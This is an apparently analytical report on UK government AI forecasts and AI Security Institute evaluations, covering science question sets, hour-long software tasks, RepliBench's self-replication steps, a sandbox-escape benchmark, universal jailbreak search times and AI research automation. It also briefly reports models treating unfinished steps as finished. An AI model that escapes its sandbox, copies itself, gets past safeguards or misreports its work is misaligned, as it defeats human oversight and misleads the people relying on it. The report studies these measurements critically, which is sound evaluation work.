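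The Government Office for Science said its scenarios were not predictions, so no single event can prove them wrong. But its 2026 revision suggests some problems with the range they covered and with how well the scores fit the stories. The office cut the safety score of the Knife's Edge scenario from 4 to 1 to reflect the story more accurately. A score of 4 had always been odd for a world in which evaluators had little confidence that they could detect deception. The office also replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it considered AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". In the 2023 version, AI systems still struggled in 2030 to plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but by 2026 they could already do this. The office also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

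Comparing scores between the two editions is risky, because a 1 for capability in 2026 describes systems much more capable than those of 2026. Readers also can't reconstruct the experts' vote or see how the Government Office for Science got from extreme outcomes to the final scores, 12 of which lie between 1 and 5. The office acknowledged that experts had reviewed the scenarios quickly to meet the summit deadline and might have missed evidence. It also commissioned a small study of public views on the scenarios. Participants cared more about safety than about capability, which is useful for making policy but has no bearing on which future is likely.

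### The 2023 statements against the record

The table below covers statements from the main paper and Annexes A and B that were, or seem, specific enough to test. Some describe the position in 2023 and others are forecasts.

| Statement in 2023 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents "struggle to perform most tasks" (main paper) | Borne out for 2023 | Agents in published tests often failed, but the statement no longer describes the best ones |
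| No AI system could replicate autonomously (main paper) | Borne out for 2023, as far as outsiders can tell | Research had found agents able to do only some of the relevant tasks |
| Rapid progress would probably continue for several years (main paper) | Borne out so far | Models went from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours |
| Investment in AI would keep growing rapidly (main paper) | Borne out | Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled from 2023 to 2025 |
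| The pace of development was unlikely to slow up to 2025 (Annex B) | Borne out | Capabilities advanced quickly throughout the period |
| Open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 (Annex B) | Borne out | Closed models stayed ahead |
| Generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 (Annex B) | Borne out, narrowly | People still did part of the work in the best-known case |
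| Threats that nobody had anticipated would almost certainly emerge (Annex B) | Too vague | Almost any new kind of harm would count |
| Synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 (Annex B) | Too vague | Neither "could" nor "large" has a number |
| Political risks would become as significant as digital ones by 2025 (Annex B) | Too vague | The authors gave no common measure |
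| New companies would probably reach the frontier within 18 months, perhaps including Amazon and Apple (Annex A) | Borne out, but not for the companies named | China's DeepSeek released a leading model in January 2025 |
| Demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026 (Annex A, citing an outside estimate) | Probably not borne out | A later estimate is that public text may run out before 2030, though it measures something slightly different |
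| AGI could arrive as early as 2025 (the earliest expert estimate in Annex A) | Not borne out | In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still treated AGI as a future possibility |

The evidence for rapid progress is strong. The Government Office for Science cited figures from the testing group METR showing that the length of software tasks leading models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office cautioned that this measures one kind of work at partial reliability and doesn't mean that models can work alone for 12 hours on every task. Even so, the UK government was right in 2023 to expect rapid progress. It was perhaps too timid about agents, because it said they might soon be much better but gave no indication of how quickly.

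The statement about replication is harder to settle, because a few published tests can't establish that no system anywhere has the ability, and companies had models that outsiders couldn't examine. It is also a poor guide to later systems. Models' scores on AISI's tests of the separate steps of self-replication rose sharply over the next two years, though passing those tests doesn't show that a model could survive on the open internet.

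Annex B correctly placed open models behind closed ones, but the gap turned out to be small. Open models now reach similar ability about three months after closed ones, according to Epoch figures cited by the Government Office for Science. The office thought three months still mattered in the race between developers but was "almost nothing" for society. Officials who were reassured in 2023 that open models were behind would have had very little extra time to prepare.

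The hacking forecast came closest to being wrong. The Government Office for Science noted that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. That isn't full automation, and the case may fall outside the forecast period if the deadline was April 2025. But Annex B does not define "fully", and the remaining 10–20% would make little difference to an official defending a network.

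A correct outcome also doesn't show that the probability was right. Annex B has two clear forecasts at the "unlikely" level, one about hacking and one about a slowdown in progress, and neither event happened. If each had a 30% chance and the two were independent, the chance of neither happening would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A forecaster whose probabilities were badly wrong could easily have got the same result. Testing the government's judgement properly would take dozens of forecasts with numbers and fixed dates, and most of Annex B's statements lack a number, a date or both.

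Most of the successes are also forecasts that an existing trend would continue. These forecasts deserve some credit, since plenty of people in 2023 expected AI to stall, but their success doesn't show that the expert judgements or intelligence assessments contained any insight that was missing from the published charts.

### How opinion divided on human-level AI

In the main paper, the UK government cited surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 above 10%. It noted that the surveys had critics, and wrote that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern.

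The same person could agree with both of these seemingly opposed statements. Someone who gives human-level AI a 15% chance by 2035 and a 40% chance by 2043 is above the survey's 10% and still doesn't expect it within twenty years. The survey result is about a risk worth preparing for, while the other statement is about what researchers think will probably happen. The government should have made that distinction, because a 10% chance of something so disruptive could justify a lot of preparation even if most experts expected it not to happen.

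"Many, if not most" is also hard to interpret. It could mean 30% or 80%, and it isn't clear which researchers "other" refers to. The sentence then combines two separate opinions, since a researcher might think that human-level AI is forty years away and still worry about it a great deal.

Annex A has somewhat better information. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI anywhere from 2040 to 2068, a range that starts within twenty years of the 2023 summit and ends well after that period. The Government Office for Science cautioned that such surveys use different questions and definitions, and that some have small or unrepresentative samples. Among the experts it consulted, several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while others thought it wasn't possible at all.

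The main paper has the same problem on loss of control. The UK government wrote that "many experts" thought it very unlikely and that "many experts" were concerned about it. It was fair to treat both sides respectfully and call the risk hotly disputed, but readers couldn't tell whether experts were split evenly or nine to one.

The Government Office for Science sometimes reported a majority view. In Annex A it wrote that, on balance, the experts it consulted did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading companies, and that most thought policy intervention would be necessary. It consulted only about 50 people, so it could also have reported how many held each view on AGI, with company employees listed separately.

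## AISI's private tests in biology, chemistry and autonomous work

The 2023 annexes estimated how much AI would help someone misuse biology or chemistry, but based this on few measurements. AISI began publishing such measurements in May 2024. By December 2025 it was reporting that AI models had "far surpassed PhD-level experts" in parts of both sciences. It also reported steep gains in software work and in the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Most of these results come from tasks that AISI keeps secret.

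### The first results, in 2024

AISI had about two dozen researchers when it set out its plans in February 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). In April it tested five publicly available models, which *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published that May, lists only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know which models had been tested or whether the institute had access to the latest versions.

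AISI asked the models over 600 questions about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and contained misconceptions that the model had to notice. Others covered niche topics that only a specialist would raise. Most of the models did about as well as people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Yellow gave more incomplete answers than the experts, and Green was slightly weaker. Purple beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology, but models sometimes invented commands when writing code for laboratory robots.

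The models did much worse at carrying out tasks than at answering questions. UK AISI gave three of them software tools and a set of practical problems, such as repairing a faulty Linux machine. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour, and Green completed under 10%. No model finished any of the long tasks, which could take a person four to twenty hours. On those, the models made good plans but didn't test their work enough, and sometimes treated unfinished steps as finished.

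(The same exercise covered cyber skills and safeguards. The best models solved over half of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. With simple attacks, AISI got all four of the models it tried to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.)

AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and reported on them jointly in November and December 2024. AISI withheld its own biology findings from both reports, which included only US AISI's. The biology results for Claude came from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Without extra software, Claude scored well below human experts in every area tested except reading tables. With software tools, it beat them on questions about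 DNA and protein sequences. On the same kind of question, o1 with tools came close to the experts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

LAB-Bench is a useful test of whether a model can assist a biologist. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that LAB-Bench is much less informative about real-world danger than VCT, which tests practical skills usually learned in a laboratory. The public therefore got detailed results on a test of limited relevance to weapons, while the British results, which may have been more relevant, stayed inside government and the companies.

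AISI did publish its results on software and reasoning tasks, just over half of which it had adapted from METR's. The upgraded Claude succeeded on 66% of software engineering attempts, against 64% for the previous version and 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A month later, o1 succeeded on 50%. The setup could easily explain the lower score, since US AISI and UK AISI had received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. On one group of tasks involving faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for the older o1-preview.

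The two reports also show how noisy results on single tasks can be. One task, which would take an expert about an hour, was to build a fake copy of an AI company's programming interface. The upgraded Claude completed it in 20% of attempts in the November report and 60% in the December report. The model was the same, but AISI recorded at most 20 attempts in either report, and the software around the model may have changed. The November report also says that AISI ran some tasks fewer times than it intended and might have recorded technical faults as failures by the model.

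### Why the tasks are private

The AI Security Institute withholds its high-risk tasks because even a question about a dangerous procedure might contain information that someone could misuse. A state body can also draw on security information that a university doesn't have, which the institute has listed among the benefits of government testing. A test that reflects classified knowledge of real threats would be hard to publish.

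Keeping the test questions private also helps prevent memorisation, which could have inflated the older exam and MMLU scores. In May 2024 UK AISI checked for this in its cyber tests by writing ten new puzzles. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that leaked solutions had not inflated the scores much. This doesn't settle the question for biology, where much more of the relevant text is online.

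Outsiders can't check AISI's private tests by inspecting the answers or running the questions on another model, as they can with LAB-Bench. In 2024 AISI announced that it was setting up an external panel to review its future publications. The panel could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if its members could see the questions.

Building the private test suites took thousands of hours, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. If the questions become too easy for models, or if they leak, AISI has to do much of that work again.

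### Questions about biology and chemistry

For the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute used two private sets of over 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Models answer in their own words. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easy to mark automatically, but open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model knows.

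US AISI's work on o1 supports this choice. Its staff rewrote five types of LAB-Bench question so that the model had to produce the answer itself, and o1 and most of the other models generally scored lower. They had probably been getting some marks by eliminating implausible options. (Open questions can also be harsh. US AISI and UK AISI report that many of o1's wrong answers were numbers that were off by one.)

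Human experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. AISI reported the models' results relative to those scores, so a biology result 60% above the experts' score is about 61% of the available marks. The table converts this and other results in the Trends Report to percentages of the available marks. A relative score of −0.4 means 40% below the experts' score.

| Test | Expert score | Model's relative score | Model's actual score |
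|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, models from 2022 | 38% | −0.4 | about 23% |
| Biology questions, best models in 2025 | 38% | +0.6 | about 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting, best models in 2025 | 44% | almost +0.9 | almost 84% |

A model can therefore far surpass PhD-level experts and still get roughly four questions in ten wrong, depending on how AISI counts partly correct answers. A trained biologist would probably notice and ignore many of the wrong answers, but a novice, whom officials worry about more, often couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

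Experts could score low on this test and still be good at their jobs, because AISI made the questions difficult on purpose and someone with a PhD in one branch of biology may know little about another. A model trained on text about every branch has a big advantage on such a broad test. It might have a much smaller advantage, or none, over a person answering questions only about their own speciality.

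Relative scores also make different tests hard to compare, because the highest possible lead depends on the experts' score. A model with a perfect score would beat the experts by 163% on the biology questions but by only 108% on the chemistry ones. The AI Security Institute wrote that performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up" with biology. That is true of the relative scores, but any model that beats the chemistry experts by more than about 27% has earned a larger share of the marks than the best model did in biology. Publishing the actual scores alongside the relative ones would have avoided this problem.

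The date of the crossover is slightly uncertain too. According to the Trends Report, models first beat the biology experts at the beginning of 2024. But in the April 2024 tests, most models only matched the experts, and none was clearly ahead overall. AISI may have used different questions by then, or a better version of the same model. AISI's charts place each model at its original release date, even where a later version was tested.

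Some questions in both sets test *troubleshooting*, or working out why an experiment has failed. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. The first model to outperform them appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did so. These scores are a better measure of practical help than scores on general knowledge, because people without training tend to get stuck when experiments fail. The best result was almost 84%, high enough to make the remaining errors a smaller obstacle.

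### Images, written protocols and DNA design

People in a laboratory often can't describe a problem well enough to ask about it in words, so the AI Security Institute also gave models photographs with the kind of questions a novice might ask. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three groups of tasks. Until recently, the models' answers were far worse than the advice a PhD student could give, but in mid-2025 a model beat the experts for the first time. A perfect score would be only 56% higher than the experts' 64%, so a modest lead on that group may be more impressive than a large one elsewhere.

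In the next family of tests, models write a whole protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink set out the method in *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024) because most existing tests used short questions, which show little about whether a model can help with a long piece of work. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing and the protocol would not work. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

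AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. This is the best safeguard in the science tests, because an experiment works or fails regardless of what the grader thought of the instructions. But the Trends Report doesn't say how many protocols were tested this way or how AISI chose them. If staff picked only the highest-scoring ones, the check shows that a very high score is meaningful, but not that 5 is the right threshold.

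In its list of milestones, the AI Security Institute also wrote that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols. The detailed account gives no expert score for this task and compares only speed, with models taking seconds to do what takes an expert several hours. Readers can be fairly confident that models write usable protocols, but less confident about how those protocols compare with an expert's.

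Models were less successful at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The design is a text file, so an AI agent could in principle do all the work on a computer. It has to find the right pieces of DNA in online databases and put them together correctly. AISI tested the search in an easier version, where the model received the database references, and a harder one, where it had only general instructions and had to work out what to look for. Models have improved enough to find the pieces even in the harder version.

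Models still struggled to design a plasmid from beginning to end, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. The AI Security Institute nonetheless called AI-assisted plasmid design a "major shift" and suggested the work might now take days instead of weeks. This could be right for a specialist who uses a model for the searching and does the assembly themselves, but it doesn't follow for someone who needs the model to do everything. The report includes no measurement of the time saved.

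### Hour-long software tasks

AISI's tests of autonomous work measure what a model can do without a person guiding it. The main result is that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

The joint reports of 2024 give figures for the period between. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI recorded average success rates of 12% for o1 and 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks of an hour or more. Those figures fall between the other two, but they come from only three groups of tasks, and most of the successes were on the fake programming interface. Neither model completed the longest task, a data-cleaning problem that would take an expert six hours. The Trends Report probably used a larger or different selection of tasks, so the figures from the three dates show the direction of change but not a precise rate.

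The times people need for these tasks are also estimates. In 2024 AISI mostly used METR's timings of people doing the tasks, and experts' guesses where there were no timings. It argued that small errors hardly matter, because a task of six or ten hours would support much the same conclusion as one of eight. That is fair for long tasks but less convincing near the one-hour line, where mistaking a 50-minute task for a 70-minute one would count it as long instead of short.

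The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the tasks are also well defined. The model receives a clear goal and a working computer, and a program can check the result. An hour of a software engineer's actual work might include finding out what a colleague wants or deciding that a request is a bad idea, so a model that completes 40% of AISI's hour-long tasks has not automated 40% of an engineer's working hours.

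### RepliBench and self-replication

RepliBench is AISI's benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. A model would have to obtain its own trained parameters, get access to computers, install itself on them and stay there. Each task is a simplified piece of this process, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

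The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. These averages cover 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and the Trends Report doesn't explain why the AI Security Institute left out the other nine. If those are harder, the averages across all 20 would be lower. The growth is probably real either way, since all the models in the comparison were tested on the same 11.

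AISI added that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would have only about a 13% chance of completing all four, by the same arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to long answers. The true figure would probably be lower, because the models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep their access.

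This is a reasonable basis for calm about the models of 2025, but less so for later ones. If the chance of success at each step rose from 60% to 90%, the chance of completing all four would rise from 13% to 66%. Companies could also improve their identity checks in response, which the benchmark can't measure.

RepliBench also measures only ability. AISI defines self-replication as a model copying itself without explicit instructions, but in the tests the model receives a task and tries to complete it. A high score shows that a model could do some of the steps if someone asked it to or it had another reason to. AISI reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

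### From test scores to danger

The AI Security Institute's "experts" have varied backgrounds. It compared the models it tested with PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", giving the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about which research is dangerous but have spent little time in a laboratory. The groups can also be small. In May 2024 two experts answered each basic biology question and three answered each advanced chemistry question, while eleven people shared the advanced biology questions. With so few people, replacing one weak respondent with a strong one could move the baseline by several points.

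A shift of a few percentage points would not erase the models' lead of about 23 points over the experts in biology. It would matter more for the claim that models overtook the experts in a particular month, or for close results such as the early ones with images.

The AI graders are a bigger source of doubt, because almost every science result depends on them. In 2024 UK AISI compared its grader with human experts. Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked an answer as correct when the humans had marked it as incorrect. But the grader and the humans often disagreed about which answers were partly right. Their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human graders was 0.8.

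If a fifth of a model's answers deserved half a mark and the grader gave full marks to half of those, the score would be 5 points too high. That is much less than the lead over the biology experts. The error would partly cancel out if the grader also marked people's answers too high by the same amount, but not if it gave extra marks to the long, tidy answers that models tend to write. AISI improved the grader after the 2024 exercise, and it said in the Trends Report that checking such graders was still a major part of its work.

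Other researchers have had similar difficulties. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, used an AI grader on laboratory instructions written by models and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. Further work at RAND compared several ways of improving graders on essays, biology questions and harmful requests. The best method, which used a single rubric (a marking guide), cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The size of that improvement is encouraging, but it also shows how inaccurate a simple grader can be.

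Automatic marking can also make scores too low. In the 2024 software tests, a model could fail because of a small formatting mistake in work that a person would have accepted, and AISI did not check every attempt for such cases. AISI also often can't fine-tune the models and doesn't let them use as much computing power as possible, which may also make its results too low. In both joint reports, the testers spent much less on each task than a human would have cost.

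The largest limitation of the question sets is that a good written answer doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. In 2023, Annex B predicted that materials, equipment and hands-on skill would remain obstacles to making weapons, and a written test can't show whether they still are. AISI has begun to study this by watching novices work in a laboratory with an AI model's help. The question sets support the narrower conclusion that a lack of good written advice is a much weaker obstacle than it was in 2023. That alone is a reason for concern about anyone who has the equipment and some training but lacks specialist knowledge.

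### New work in 2026

As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog index listed no new scores for the question sets, the protocol tasks or RepliBench, so the published figures for all three stop at models from 2025. AISI was still testing in these fields, but its new posts were about different questions.

In March, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break out of the closed environments they run in. It addresses a concern related to those behind RepliBench, since a model would usually have to escape such an environment before copying itself elsewhere.

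Two posts on biology followed on 26 October. For one, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. Developers sometimes restrict access to a tool because it could be dangerous, but this offers no protection if an agent can copy the tool from the scientific paper. The other post was about removing hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. AISI found that this removed dangerous abilities and kept useful ones, but that further training might restore the dangerous ones.

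In a post from the summer, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power in agent tests changed how capable a model appeared, how difficult the tasks it solved were and how quickly the frontier seemed to move. The older results therefore depend partly on the limits used. In May 2024 AISI allowed 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one. The Trends Report gives no token budget for the hour-long software tasks, so it is unclear how much higher than 40% the models of mid-2025 would have scored with a larger budget.

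## Public benchmarks and company figures in AISI's reports

Some of AISI's evidence came from outside. It used a public software benchmark to judge how much scaffolds help, and scores from two outside organisations to compare open models with closed ones. Its directors relied on figures from AI companies in their November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister about those companies automating their own research. Public tests have faults that AISI can't correct, and almost nobody outside a company can check the company's internal figures.

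### SWE-bench and the value of scaffolds

The AI Security Institute used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, to compare two kinds of agent over time. The first was the strongest model of the day in a basic scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. The second was the strongest model in the best scaffold any outside developer had built by then. A public benchmark suited this comparison because outside developers could build scaffolds for it, which they couldn't do for AISI's private tasks.

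Agents with elaborate scaffolds had their biggest lead over those with basic scaffolds in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation, so a good scaffold improved performance at least as much as a new model did.

"Almost 40%" could mean a proportional increase or an increase in percentage points. If the basic agent solved 40% of the problems, the first would take it to about 56% and the second to nearly 80%. AISI more likely meant a proportional increase, because it wrote "percentage points" when it described the gain from a better scaffold in its own cyber experiment.

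That gain was nearly 10 points, on a single model. The SWE-bench comparison probably overstates the benefit of scaffolds more, because AISI took the best of many scaffolds, and developers could tune theirs to the benchmark. Luck alone would not explain much of the gap. If twenty equally good scaffolds each attempted 500 problems, the top scorer would typically be about 4 points above the average by chance. Tuning could add a lot more, and it might not help on other software.

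In February 2026, two months after the Trends Report came out, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used 500-problem version of the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

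AISI's report refers only to "SWE-bench", so the audit may not cover exactly the same problems. But the original is unlikely to be better than the Verified version, which was an attempt to remove bad problems.

The finding that scaffolds helped in 2024 still holds after the audit. Faulty tests and memorised problems would affect a model in either scaffold, so they probably didn't create the gap, and AISI's cyber experiment also suggests that scaffolds helped. The exact size of the gap is much less certain. The later convergence between the two kinds of agent is the least well supported finding, since scores would bunch together near 84% even if scaffolds still mattered as much as before. AISI had already warned that saturation might be the cause, and the audit makes this more plausible.

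### Capability and resistance to misuse

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether more capable models are better at refusing harmful requests. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a public set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with the average success rate of attacks against each model. The attacks came from a public competition that AISI had worked on with the security company Gray Swan AI. The relationship was very weak, with an R² of 0.097.

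R² measures how much the best straight line through the data reduces the sum of squared prediction errors, compared with guessing the average every time. Using a model's GPQA score to predict how often attacks succeed against it reduces that sum by about 10%. The typical error shrinks by only about 5%, so the GPQA score is almost useless for predicting how well a model resists attack.

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether this is statistically significant depends on the number of models, since the usual test requires a correlation of about 0.44 with 20 models but only 0.28 with 50. The relationship could also be stronger within each company than it is overall, if every company's models became safer as they improved but the companies started from very different levels.

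AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into them. The R² doesn't establish this, because it doesn't identify what causes the roughly 90% of the variation left unexplained. AISI has better evidence from another comparison, in which experts needed much longer to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse than to get past its safeguards in other areas. General capability can't explain that difference, since the model was the same.

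The best-known safeguard result in the Trends Report comes from only two leading models, released six months apart. AISI's experts tested each for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

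The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release for the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* likewise described jailbreaking as "becoming harder with time". But two models are too few to establish a trend. AISI described them only as two leading systems, so they may not be successive models from one company. It also found that some very recent models gave way to basic attacks while others took experts many hours to jailbreak. A different pair from the same six months could have shown no progress, or a decline.

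The ratio also depends heavily on the 10-minute figure for the first search. If that search had taken 20 minutes, the improvement would have been about 20-fold, and if it had taken 5, more than 80-fold. Treating the ratio as a growth rate would give a 1,600-fold increase in the following year, from seven hours to 11,200, which is about six years of full-time work for one expert.

The test still shows that at least one company had made jailbreaking much harder for experts, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. But the experts succeeded in the end, and the two attacks, once found, worked about equally well. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It also cautioned that when a model answers a request it was supposed to refuse, the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice.

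### How far open models lag

Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove them and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. The delay before open models catch up with closed ones therefore matters to governments. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor how people use it, and defenders have some time to prepare. Once an open model has the same ability, nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

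In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months. The lower figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The upper one comes from METR's time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time. AISI did the calculation, but other organisations supplied the scores. (It called the models "open-source", which by its own definition means that the training process is public too. Some were probably only open-weight.)

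AISI took each closed model that had been at the frontier, found the first open model to equal or beat its score, and counted the months between the two release dates. This method can't give an exact lag for a closed model that no open model has matched yet, only that the lag is at least as long as the time since the closed model's release.

Suppose companies release better closed models in January, May and September, and an analyst stops counting in December. Open models match the January model in July and the May model in October, so the lags are six and five months. No open model has matched the September model by December. If the analyst leaves that model out, the average lag is 5.5 months. If an open model matches it the following September, its lag is twelve months and the average rises to 7.7 months.

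The bias is worst for the newest models. A closed model released three months before the cut-off can enter the average only if an open model caught up within three months. Recent models therefore add only short lags to the average, and the gap can seem to be narrowing when it isn't. AISI marked the unmatched models with dotted lines on its Artificial Analysis chart, but doesn't explain in the text whether the four-month estimate allows for them.

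AISI called the eight-month figure an upper bound, possibly because METR had not tested every open model. An untested model could have caught up earlier, which would make the measured lag too long. But the lag has no upper bound yet for closed models that no open model has matched.

AISI suggested two reasons why the estimates differ. Developers behind the frontier may put more effort into doing well on popular benchmarks, in which case the four-month figure makes open models look better than they are. Or open models may be weaker at long tasks, in which case both figures could be right for different kinds of work. Either way, the METR figure is more relevant to an official worried about long, unsupervised cyber-attacks.

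The claim that the gap had narrowed over two years also needs qualifying, because according to AISI the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and after that the trend depended on the tests used. Transformer wrote that the gap had "considerably narrowed", without mentioning either this or the fact that the scores came from outside AISI.

AISI later measured the lag between open and closed models with its own tests, in a July 2026 study that covered only cyber skills. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The table compares these estimates with the Epoch figure that the Government Office for Science cited in 2026.

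| Measure | Who produced the scores | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 2025 | Artificial Analysis | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, 2025 | METR | up to 8 months |
| General ability, cited in 2026 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| Cyber skills, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |

Only the last two rows use methods similar enough to show a change over time. The midpoint of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5, so open models probably did catch up somewhat in cyber skills, but the ranges overlap, and a lag of six and a half months would fit both. Comparing the July result with the four to eight months in the Trends Report doesn't show that nothing changed, because the earlier estimate covered general ability and longer tasks of several kinds.

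The summary of the July study also measures the lag by starting with an open model and looking back for closed models of similar ability. This method doesn't require waiting for open models to catch up, but it can miss a sudden jump at the frontier. If a company had released a far better closed model in June, GLM-5.2 would still have matched the same older models, so the measured lag would have stayed the same.

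All of these estimates count from public release dates. According to AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, as reported by the business news site Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Open models are therefore further behind the companies' strongest models than any of these estimates suggest.

### Company figures in the November 2026 letter

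The letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is about AI R&D automation. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, defines this as the growing delegation of AI research to AI systems. Agents already write code and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If AI did all of this without human involvement, each system could build a better successor, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

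AISI's directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inc. Russia reported that they warned automation could substantially speed up AI progress as early as 2027. The evidence included three years of AISI's research and work by independent groups, but the most striking numbers came from two companies.

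In August 2026, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks at Anthropic, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the company's research. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding pay in shares.

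None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If all of Anthropic's research tasks were the same size and Claude completed its 26% instantly, without taking up anyone's time, people would still have to do the other 74%, and the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work. In the September post that introduced the 26% figure, Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

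OpenAI's figures are just as hard to interpret. Six days of agent work are worth six days of a researcher's time only if the work is as good and somebody would have wanted it done anyway. The cost comparison uses customer prices, which may differ from what OpenAI spends to run the agents. It also leaves out the shares researchers receive, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company. If researchers received as much in shares as in salary, the agents' work would cost about the same as the researchers instead of twice as much. Readers also can't compare the two companies' figures, because one company reported a proportion of tasks and the other reported hours per researcher.

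In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. METR published an outside assessment of the company in November. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures use different baseline periods, but progress needn't rise in proportion to the amount of code written.

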